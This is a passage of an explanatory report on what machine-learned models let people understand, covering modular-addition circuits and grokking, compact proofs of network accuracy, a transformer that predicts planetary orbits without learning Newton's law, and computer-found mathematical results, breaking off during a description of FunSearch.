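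Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are noticeably present where the network first represents the numbers, and later parts of the network use five of those six. A formula with five cosines, one for each of these frequencies, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores (113 for each pair of numbers). In a layer of 512 neurons, 433 each have a single frequency that accounts for more than 85% of the variation in their activity.

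Changing the network gave more convincing evidence. The researchers measured the effect of each change by the loss, a measure of error that also accounts for the network's confidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%, so the rest of what the network computed was slightly harmful. The researchers also found ten directions in the neurons' activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that rates all 113 answers equally likely.

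This is strong evidence, though mainly about one network. Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar results for other sizes and other prime numbers. A person can predict the network's answers using ordinary addition alone, but knowing the frequencies lets them predict what will happen if somebody damages the network, which is much closer to the kind of understanding Páez asks for.

### How the memorised answers disappeared

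Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to study how training had gone. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them.

During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and hardly used the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, but its loss on new pairs stayed flat. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after this gradual change, between about passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded.

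The likely cause is weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the weights. It plays the same role as the penalty λ × size that designers put on decision trees. Memorising the answers takes larger weights than the trigonometric method, so once both fit the training pairs, weight decay pushes the network towards the trigonometric method. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not make the jump without weight decay or a similar penalty. With enough training data, they learned to handle new pairs without delay.

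*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a test of this explanation. If memorising and generalising compete in this way, a network that has generalised should go back to memorising after further training on too few examples. Researchers then observed this and called it "ungrokking".

Weight decay is only loosely a preference for conciseness, because it makes weights smaller without reducing their number. The measurements also relied on frequencies that Nanda and colleagues learned from the finished network, and they say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come.

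### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can add every pair of numbers correctly using different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied addition modulo 59 and called the method above the "clock". It has to multiply cosines and sines, which a transformer can do with attention, the part that sets how much to take from each input. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks in which attention was fixed, so that they could only add the two numbers' positions with equal weight. These networks learned a different method, which the researchers called the "pizza".

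A 12-hour clock shows how the pizza method works. To add 10 and 3, the method takes the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 12.5. Doubling 12.5 gives 25, and subtracting 24 gives the right answer, 1. For 5 and 8, the halfway point is in the opposite direction, towards 6.5, and doubling that gives 13, which is also 1 on the clock. All pairs with the same answer have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line a point is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

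The pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The halfway point is the centre of the clock for both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and for those the right answer scores only slightly higher than the others. The clock method's score for an answer *c* is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The pizza method's score is that score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is close to zero for nearly opposite numbers.

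This gave Zhong and colleagues ways to tell the methods apart. When they cut the fixed-attention network down to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network added 32.8% of pairs correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, while a network with ordinary attention got every pair right with three. As they increased the strength of attention from none to normal, the networks switched rather sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength.

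Only 34% of the researchers' one-layer transformers met their standard for arranging the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The standard was strict, so some of the others may have come close. But neither explanation covers most of the networks they trained, and they left the remaining methods, such as arranging numbers along a line, for later study.

### One algorithm or two

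If networks trained on the same task and data learn different methods, researchers may have to work out each network's method from scratch. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and pizza methods are two versions of a single, more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

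The exact Chinese remainder theorem splits a large problem into smaller ones. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, so 60 + 41 modulo 91 can be found from the remainders when the sum, 101, is divided by 7 and by 13. Those remainders are 3 and 10, respectively. The only number from 0 to 90 with both remainders is 10, so the answer is 10.

Since 113 is prime, it can't be split like this, but each frequency still picks out a group of likely answers. For 50 + 80, frequency 14 gives its highest scores to 17, 9, 25, 1 and 33, which are eight apart. Frequency 41 gives its highest scores to 17, 6, 28, 108 and 39, which are eleven apart on the circle. Only 17 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups "approximate cosets" and say clocks and pizzas both find the answer by combining them.

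Their account predicts that the number of frequencies grows very slowly with the modulus, which is the number of possible answers. By their theorem, when there are 113 possible answers, six random frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.6 points ahead of every other on the scale of the table above. For 1,130 possible answers, eight frequencies are enough. The researchers trained networks with moduli of many sizes, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. They also replaced the neurons in networks of one to four layers with the simple waves their account describes, and many of the networks stayed just as accurate.

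One exception to this prediction is a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable way of representing the numbers. It learns nearly every possible frequency, and the number of these is about half the modulus. McCracken and colleagues can switch between the two outcomes by adding a layer, but they say they don't know why this happens.

Whether these networks all use one algorithm depends on how much detail a description should include. McCracken and colleagues compare their method to a standard graph-search algorithm, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but a more abstract description also predicts less. A reader can learn from theirs that a network combines a few frequencies, but not that pizza networks have trouble with opposite numbers.

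Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, have since made the stronger claim that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined what reaches the neurons in trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found the same flat disc of halfway points in the supposed clock as in the pizza. This evidence comes directly from the original networks, but nobody outside the group seems to have checked it yet, and some later work still uses the older account. For example, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), which builds a "multilingual" version of the addition task, treats it as established that Nanda and colleagues' network uses the clock.

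Other variants may exist. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square waves, which have corners instead of smooth curves, also become perfectly accurate as they get wider.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

So far the evidence for each explanation has been a collection of percentages, and it isn't obvious how to compare them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose a single test, which is to use the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. A good explanation should give a short proof and a figure close to the true accuracy. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to check it.

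At one extreme, proving that a network is right at least 0% of the time takes no steps. At the other, running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works, but takes a very long time.

Gross and colleagues tried this on a task even simpler than addition. The network reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 networks, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The networks work by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is 1 smaller. For the list 60, 59, 59, 59, the 60 gets about 53% of the attention and each 59 about 16%. If the largest number is further ahead, it gets nearly all the attention.

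There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The researchers shortened the proof in stages:

- They proved that if the network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied lists made from the same numbers. That leaves a number of cases on the order of 64³, or about 262,000.
- They then grouped together all the numbers well below the largest and assumed that the network always faces the worst of them. That leaves a number of cases on the order of 64².
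- Finally they replaced parts of the network with simpler approximations and assumed that the errors do as much damage as possible.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Smaller numbers grouped | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |
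| With further approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The "averaging" in the fourth row gives a stronger guarantee when a proof adds up worst cases. Suppose two parts of the network contribute 10 and 0 to the score in one situation, and 0 and 10 in another. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can only guarantee 0. Moving the average of one part into the other before looking for the worst case avoids this, and here it doubled the provable accuracy.

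Even 28.3% is well above the accuracy of a program that always answered 63, which would be right about 6% of the time. But the last proof is hardly shorter than the one that guarantees 70.2%. Its advantage in length would appear only in networks that handle many more numbers.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of building a proof. The shorter proofs tended to explain more details of the network. Among proofs that used the same approximation, the guarantee was better for networks that the approximation fitted more closely. Both results support using proofs to grade explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also favour the method because it rewards both simplicity and accuracy. But a proof of two million operations is short for a computer and not for a person, so the score measures how much of the network's behaviour an explanation accounts for, not how easily a person can follow it. Gross and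 colleagues admit that their proofs did not lead to any really new insight into the networks.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was noise. The part of the network that compares numbers is the product of several tables of weights. That product is almost exactly a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. But multiplying the tables out is slow. Approximating each table separately is quicker but leaves a small error in each.

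A proof then has to allow for the worst way those errors could combine. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is usually around 10, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it can show that the errors can't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues found that the worst case for the comparing part was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why the errors in a network stay small.

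If they are right, a short explanation can be true and useful without a short proof. A weak guarantee would then be poor evidence against an explanation, though a strong guarantee would still support it. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens instead of guarantees about the worst case.

### The part of the addition network left unexplained

The method also showed that researchers had understood the addition network less well than they thought. Nanda and colleagues described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons compute the second from the first. Zhong and colleagues had checked the same step in the pizza algorithm by running every input, which by Gross's standard counts as no understanding of the step.

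*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the neurons in pizza networks that add modulo 59 double an angle, as in the step from 12.5 to 25 on the 12-hour clock. Each neuron responds most strongly when the halfway point lies in a particular direction, and not at all when it lies on the opposite side. The neuron then raises the scores of the answers near twice its direction. On the 12-hour clock, neurons that respond most to 12.5 or to 6.5 both raise the score of 1 the most.

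One neuron's votes are a crude guide, but in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, one frequency had over a hundred neurons, with directions spaced about three degrees apart. Adding up their votes is like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, a method that students learn in calculus. As the number of neurons grows, the total approaches

∫ ReLU[cos(*s* + *φ*)] cos(*kc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

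Here *φ* fixes a neuron's direction and runs once round the circle, and *k* is the frequency, written as an angle. The direction of the halfway point is *s* = *k*(*a* + *b*)/2, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The right-hand side is the score from the clock method, apart from the factor of ⅔. (The pizza's weakness for opposite numbers is an extra factor that multiplies both sides.)

With this account, Yip and colleagues could put an upper bound on the error of the neurons' sum without running every input. They proved that the error is at most 48% to 70% of the average size of the exact result, depending on the frequency. The actual error is 3% to 5%. A bound of 100% or more would be uninformative, so the proof shows that the account captures something real. But the bound is at least ten times too high, for much the same reason as before. Some rectangles are too wide and others too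 narrow, so their errors partly cancel, and the researchers found no quick way to prove how much.

They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. Of the 151 networks in total, 100 met their condition that every neuron has the same main frequency coming in and going out. In those 100, the actual error was under 10% for 82% of the frequencies they checked. So the account describes many of these networks well, but not all.

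They also explained why a network that mostly uses the pizza method can produce scores that look like the clock method's. Their main network has fixed attention and so should use the pizza method, but the clock formula fitted its final scores better (an R² of 0.98, against 0.86 for the pizza formula). The cause is a second, weaker wave in each neuron, at twice the main frequency. It adds to the right answer's score just when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the pizza method is weak. Researchers who look only at the scores may therefore name the wrong method.

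### How far this has gone in larger models

By 2026, compact proofs still mostly covered small networks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes earlier proofs for modular addition and for similar operations on other mathematical objects, in which more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. According to the paper, the main obstacle for larger models is that people have written these proofs by hand.

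*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents programs that provide a different kind of guarantee. They search image models for circuits, the parts responsible for a particular behaviour, and prove that their results hold over continuous ranges of inputs. This helps researchers check that they have found the right parts, but somebody still has to work out what those parts compute.

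The explanation of addition has been extended to more tasks than the proofs have. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends it to multiplication, which becomes addition of exponents when numbers are written as powers of the same number. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. A network can add the exponents on a circle. Earlier researchers had analyzed multiplication using the frequencies that suit addition and found no clear pattern, another case where what looks simple depends on the terms used to describe it. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a two-layer transformer that looks up the values of letters and then adds them, again with waves of this kind.

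Researchers trained each of these networks for one small task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights that learned from ordinary text, answers questions about hours, days and months. Asked for the month four months after November, the model adds 11 and 4 in base 10 to get 15, using waves much like those in the small networks, and then converts 15 to March. It could in principle have added on a 12-month cycle instead. The paper traces part of this addition to 28 neurons. It covers mainly the adding step, and only for these three kinds of question.

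## A model that predicts planetary orbits without a law of gravity

The method that researchers found in the addition networks was one that people could recognise and check. Planetary motion is a harder test, because two very different short descriptions both predict where a planet will go. Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of an orbit without mentioning forces. Newton's law of gravitation, published about seventy years later, gives the force between a star and a planet as

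*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Together with Newton's laws of motion, it explains why orbits are ellipses, and it also covers tides and falling apples.

A network that predicts orbits accurately may therefore have learned something like Kepler's description, something like Newton's, or neither. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether such a network has learned something like Newton's.

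### The simulated solar systems

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. The planets did not attract one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. The program used Kepler's equation to calculate where each planet was on its ellipse at a given time.

The network was a transformer with 109 million weights. It took in lists of positions, recorded either a week or six months apart, and learned to predict the next one. The researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins, from −50 to 50 AU (one AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and gave each bin its own symbol, much as a language model has a symbol for each word. They had also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but that worked less well.

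The network's predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a program that always repeats the planet's last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

### How the probe works

When a few examples don't settle the answer to a new case, every learning system has to generalize from them, and its inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to use. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should generalize using Newtonian quantities, as a physicist would.

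A simpler task that they also studied shows the idea. A counter starts at the left end of a line with five places, and a network reads its moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave the counter in the second place. If the network has learned to keep track of places, it should treat these two lists alike when it learns something new. The probe tests this as follows:

1. Decide what the state is, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next. Here it is the counter's place.
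2. Invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state, for instance by labelling each place 0 or 1 at random.
3. Take a fresh copy of the trained network for each task and train it a little further on about a hundred examples. This is called fine-tuning.
4. Compare the copies' answers on other lists of moves. Lists that end in the same place should get the same answer, and lists that end in different places should often get different ones.

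The transformer's top prediction on this task was always a legal move. But it scored 0.48 for treating lists of moves that lead to the same place alike and 0.68 for telling different places apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the answers carry no information about the place. An older type of network, the LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same two measures.

Networks trained on the board game Othello suggest why good predictions aren't enough. They tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. A network that only has to name a legal move needs information about which moves are legal, but not about the rest of the board.

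For planets, the state consists of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. These vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues measured how far apart the copies' answers were and compared them with those of an "oracle", a program given the true state. The network did badly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

### Five formulas from one network

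The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict forces directly, using the eight planets of our solar system. They gave it the correct force vectors at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

Next they fine-tuned the model on about 9,000 simulated systems to predict the size of the force. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. The search could use addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines, so it could have found Newton's formula. They ran it five times, each on a different random sample of 1,000 predictions, which they called a galaxy.

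| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. If *m*₁ in the formula for galaxy 2 is the planet's mass in units of the Sun's, it is at most a thousandth in these simulations, and the formula gives 0.54 for every planet.

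Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the table is only weak evidence for this. They fine-tuned only one network, and the five galaxies were random samples from the same set of test cases. If no short formula fits the predictions well, the search will return whichever formula comes closest on the points it was given, and that formula will change from sample to sample. The table is still good evidence that the network's forces do not follow Newton's law.

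In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose that each method should give consistent explanations for closely related cases before anyone trusts an explanation because several methods agree on it. Symbolic regression failed that requirement on this network.

The test recovered Newton's law from the oracle all five times, so a program with the right information can pass it. But the oracle was a nearest-neighbour program, which only looks up similar stored cases and contains no law of gravitation. A network could therefore pass the test without containing one either.

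The oracle also received the masses, while the network had to infer them from positions. This is hard because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. Two planets whose masses differ by a factor of 1,000 can follow practically the same ellipse, even though the force on the heavier one is 1,000 times as large. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two correct forces from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to account for distance within each orbit.

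For a second network, trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses that both move visibly, the formula was *m*₁/*e*^*r*. This force at least weakens with distance, but far too quickly. When the distance grows from 10 to 20 AU, Newton's force falls to a quarter of its value and this one to about 1/22,000.

### A design that contained most of the law

*Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning* (2023) had already used a neural network to find the law of gravitation. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained the network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, planets and large moons. Its structure was a graph with a point for each body and a connection for each pair. One part of the network computed the force between each pair, and a fixed rule converted the forces into accelerations. Symbolic regression on the learned force gave Newton's formula, and training also produced estimates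 of the bodies' masses.

How much of the law did the researchers put in themselves? Newton's account can be taken apart:

- Forces change a body's velocity, in proportion to the force and in inverse proportion to the mass.
- Forces act between pairs of bodies, equally strongly in opposite directions.
- The same rule holds for every pair, wherever the pair is and whichever way it is turned.
- The force is proportional to both masses.
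- It falls with the square of the distance.

The design supplied the first three, and training had to find the last two. That is still a real discovery, since the inverse square is what most people mean by the law of gravitation. But only one function and a list of masses were unknown, and the researchers knew from the design exactly where in the network to look for that function. The transformer has no part designed to represent a force. Vafa and colleagues accept this contrast and call built-in knowledge of this kind a promising way to improve such models.

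### Which training choices lead to Kepler or to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest changes that would make an ordinary transformer more Newtonian. The first problem it identifies is the use of bins for coordinates. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any two words, and the network has to learn which are close together. Estimating coordinates from the published network's symbols, as weighted sums of the numbers that represent each symbol, gave an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this badly will struggle to compute distances, let alone their squares.

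The map improves with more data and fewer bins. In experiments with simple waves, the shortfall in R² grew with the number of bins to the power 1.33 and shrank with the amount of data to the power 1.15. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

Rounding causes a further difficulty. For short time steps, Newtonian prediction amounts to

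next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

For the Earth, the last term is about 0.0145 AU for a step of one week, and a bin is 0.0143 AU wide. Gravity therefore shifts the Earth by about one bin per step, while rounding three positions can add an error of up to two bins. For Neptune, the shift is about a 900th of a bin for a one-week step, and only three quarters of a bin even for a six-month step. A few consecutive positions in such data are therefore not enough to calculate the force. Fitting a curve to a long stretch of the orbit works much better, because the rounding errors average out.

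Liu and colleagues therefore went back to representing positions as ordinary numbers. Small errors accumulated until simulated planets fell into the Sun or flew away, but adding noise to the positions during training largely prevented this. With well-chosen settings, networks that used numbers predicted better at every amount of data tested than networks that used bins.

The networks still weren't Newtonian until Liu and colleagues changed how many past positions each one received as input. The table shows how well the researchers could read two kinds of quantity from the networks' activations.

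| Positions visible to the network | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network is given a long history of a planet's positions, it seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. It can't fit an ellipse directly from only two positions, and in that case its activations contain the gravitational force almost exactly.

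The result is elegant, but the researchers had again supplied part of the answer. Two positions give the planet's location and roughly its velocity, so the only term missing from the formula above is the acceleration, which a network has to compute to predict well. Every star in this experiment also had the same pull, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's location. In the systems of Vafa and colleagues, the stars' masses varied tenfold. Two positions don't reveal a star's mass, so a network limited to them could not have computed the acceleration reliably.

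The Newton-like networks were also less accurate over long forecasts, because the Kepler-like networks fit many positions and so were less sensitive to noise. Anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked a Kepler-like network.

### Whether fine-tuning destroyed what the network knew

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, think the probe is at fault. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it may damage the knowledge it is meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged, and predicted the force from a weighted sum of its activations. On 50 test sets outside the training range, the correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. A weighted sum of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's computation had made the force easier to predict.

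They also found that a planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the network after fine-tuning, but its mass was not. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, which contained stars of only one mass and so let the network take shortcuts. That explanation fits the test on our solar system, where all eight planets orbit the same star. It doesn't seem to fit the test that produced the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues sampled thousands of stars with different masses for that test.

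A correlation of 0.91 does not necessarily show that a network has learned the law of gravity. A network that predicts a planet's next position must represent the planet's next movement. Subtracting the last movement from the next one gives the acceleration, up to a constant factor. The pull on a planet should therefore be fairly easy to read off any network that predicts orbits well, including one that only fits ellipses. For example, the force can be read off Liu and colleagues' long-history network with an R² of about 0.9.

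The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their readout also differs from Newton's law. It adds a leftover expression in the distance and the star's mass to a 1/*r*² term, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/*r*² by the masses. They call the formula an approximation and say that the inverse-square law appears where the leftover expression vanishes.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-designed networks would predict forces correctly after fine-tuning. They trained nine versions of a similar transformer on 100,000 orbits, fine-tuned each on 25 correct forces per orbit, and compared the directions of the predicted and true forces. A score of 1 means the directions match, and 0 means they are at right angles on average. The plain version scored 0.34. The best scored 0.54, or an error of about 57 degrees. It used positions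 relative to the star and had extra training on how its representation of a planet changes over time. Each score comes from a single training run.

This result is more damaging than the formulas, because the missing masses can't explain it. The force on a planet always points at its star, whatever their masses, so always predicting that direction would have scored 1. The best version was even given positions measured from the star.

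Christou and colleagues also found that better forecasts don't always obey physical laws more closely. A planet's angular momentum stays constant, which is equivalent to Kepler's law of equal areas. Among the versions that used relative positions, adding a component for the geometry of pairs of bodies cut the average squared error from 0.20 to 0.06 AU². But the drift in the predicted orbits' angular momentum rose from 0.45 to 0.61 on the researchers' scale.

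### Two accounts of what is missing

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty" is usually a greater obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model than the model's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. An opaque network that recognises skin cancer can add to doctors' understanding because a lot of medical research already connects the look of a mole with the disease. A network that guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs has no such support, and learning how it works would not provide any. The asthma rule had a similar weakness, since it was easy to read but nobody had checked what connected asthma with survival.

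On this view, the orbit network has a strong link to the paths of planets and hardly any to the forces behind them. That seems right, but Sullivan's separation of opacity from evidence is less clear here than in her examples. Researchers could tell that the force predictions were wrong because they already had Newton's formula. In a field without a known formula, they might have to look inside the network to find out whether it had learned a cause or only a pattern in the data, and opacity would then keep them from getting that evidence.

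Freeborn asks instead whether the network itself understands anything. By his definition, a system understands a property of something if it meets four conditions:

- Part of the system works as an adequate model of the thing.
- That model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable "bridge principles" connect the terms of the model to the thing itself.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

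One of his examples is a physics student who predicts how many nuclei remain in a sample of radioactive barium-137m. The student's model is the equation d*N*/d*t* = −λ*N*, where *N* is the number of nuclei left, *t* is time and λ sets the rate of decay. Under the bridge principles, *t* is the time on the laboratory clock, *N* is the expected number of nuclei, and λ comes from a measured half-life. Half of the nuclei decay in about two and a half minutes, so about 250 of 1,000 nuclei are left after five minutes. The student can derive the number for any time without memorising a table, and knows that the decay slows down because fewer nuclei are left. Someone who could derive the equation from the structure of the nucleus would understand more.

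Freeborn ranks astronomers in the same way. Tycho Brahe could predict positions by filling gaps in his records, Kepler could derive them from ellipses, and Newton could derive the ellipses from a force. Gauss went further by treating gravity as a field that spreads out evenly from a point, which leads naturally to an inverse-square law.

The orbit network plausibly meets all four conditions for positions. The bins and the rules for decoding them are its bridge principles, and it works on solar systems that weren't in its training data. It doesn't meet the conditions for forces. The readout of Internò and colleagues wouldn't change that, because Freeborn doesn't count analyses that an investigator adds afterwards. Such analyses can show that a network carries some information, but not that the network can use it.

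He expects this mixture to be typical of deep learning and calls it "fractured understanding". The variables a network learns often don't match natural ones such as mass and force, and its skill comes from pieces that each work in a limited area, rather than from a few general principles. Christou and colleagues report a similar result. Their version with relative positions had an average squared error of 0.20 AU² on ordinary test orbits but 1.63 AU² over a shorter forecast on very elongated ones, although its training had included orbits that elongated.

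Almost any mixture of successes and failures looks fractured in hindsight, which weakens the hypothesis. It would be more informative if researchers could use it to predict where a network will fail.

### The network, the probe or the data

The training data mostly explain why the model learned no law of gravity. Kepler's equation generated the orbits, the planets didn't disturb one another, and the model was rewarded only for predicting the next position, so it could do the task without computing forces. The bins also made forces very hard to compute from nearby positions. Under those conditions, fitting ellipses is a good solution to the task.

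The probe is partly to blame, but less than Internò and colleagues argue. Fine-tuning can clearly damage a network, and the five formulas are poor evidence about what this one had learned. But a physicist who knew gravity would not forget which way it pulls after seeing a few examples. The probe also tests whether a network can apply what it has learned to a related problem, which is close to what this report means by understanding.

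So there is also a limited failure of understanding, because the original network predicts orbits without capturing what causes them. Nobody has shown that it fits ellipses, as Liu and colleagues' networks appear to, but its forecasts are at least as good as if it did.

A change in the middle of an orbit would distinguish the possibilities better than another readout. Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit at 1 AU when its star's mass suddenly doubles. By Newton's laws, the planet swings inwards to a third of an AU and then completes each orbit in about 140 days. A network that calculates the pull from the last few positions should recover soon after the change. One that fits a single ellipse to the planet's whole history should keep making large errors until its input no longer includes the old positions. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newton-like networks would cope better with situations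 unlike their training data, but they did not test this.

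## Mathematical results found by machines and what people learn from them

A mathematical proof covers every case, whereas physicists can test a model of orbits only on more orbits. A computer can sometimes also certify that the proof is correct. Mathematics is therefore a good place to study what people may still not understand about an answer that nobody doubts.

### Proofs too long to read

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove in 1976 that they are.

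Their strategy is easy to follow. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. It couldn't contain a country with three neighbours, because somebody could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours, so it would be enough to rule out countries with four and five neighbours in a similar way. Alfred Kempe found a correct argument for four in 1879, but his argument for five was wrong, and nobody noticed for 11 years. Appel and Haken replaced the case of five neighbours with nearly 1,500 larger arrangements of countries. They showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of these arrangements, but also that it couldn't contain any of them.

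Checking the arrangements took over 1,000 hours of computer time. Some mathematicians worried that the proof might be wrong. That worry faded after other researchers cut the list to 633 arrangements in 1997, and Georges Gonthier used a computer in 2005 to check the whole proof down to the rules of logic.

The other complaint was that the proof taught people little. Paul Halmos compared it to consulting an oracle. William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought the controversy reflected people's wish to understand the theorem and had little to do with doubts about it. The complaint is fair about the arrangements but less fair about the strategy, which a student can learn in an afternoon.

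An even longer proof concerns Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could say whether the whole numbers can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Their program ran for two days on 800 processors and produced a proof of about 200 terabytes.

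A colouring that works up to 7,824 takes less than a kilobyte, one bit per number, and anyone can check it. The 200 terabytes are needed to rule out every colouring of the numbers up to 7,825. For example, a colouring fails if 625 and 7,800 are both red while 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, because each pair forms a triple with 7,825, which then can't be either colour. The proof establishes that every colouring fails by 7,825, but it doesn't explain why this happens there and not at 6,000 or ten million. A report in Nature made much the same criticism when the result appeared.

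### Searching for a program instead of an answer

In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get answers that people could learn from. Their system, FunSearch, looks for a short program that produces the answer.

One of their problems concerns cap sets, which are made of strings of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different strings form a line if, in each position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of strings with no lines, and the problem is to find the largest one for a given *n*. For *n* = 2 there are nine strings, and the largest cap sets have four, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Adding 02 to this set would complete a line with 00 and 01, and adding 22 would complete one with 00 and 11.

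For *n* = 8 there are 6,561 strings, far too many to try every collection. FunSearch works like this:

1. The researchers write a fixed program that goes through the strings in order of priority. It keeps each one unless that would complete a line with two it has already kept. They leave open only the function that assigns the priorities.
2. A language model reads a few of the best priority functions so far and writes a new one.
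3. The computer runs the new function and counts the strings in the resulting cap set.
4. Good functions go into a pool for later rounds, and the cycle repeats, up to millions of times.

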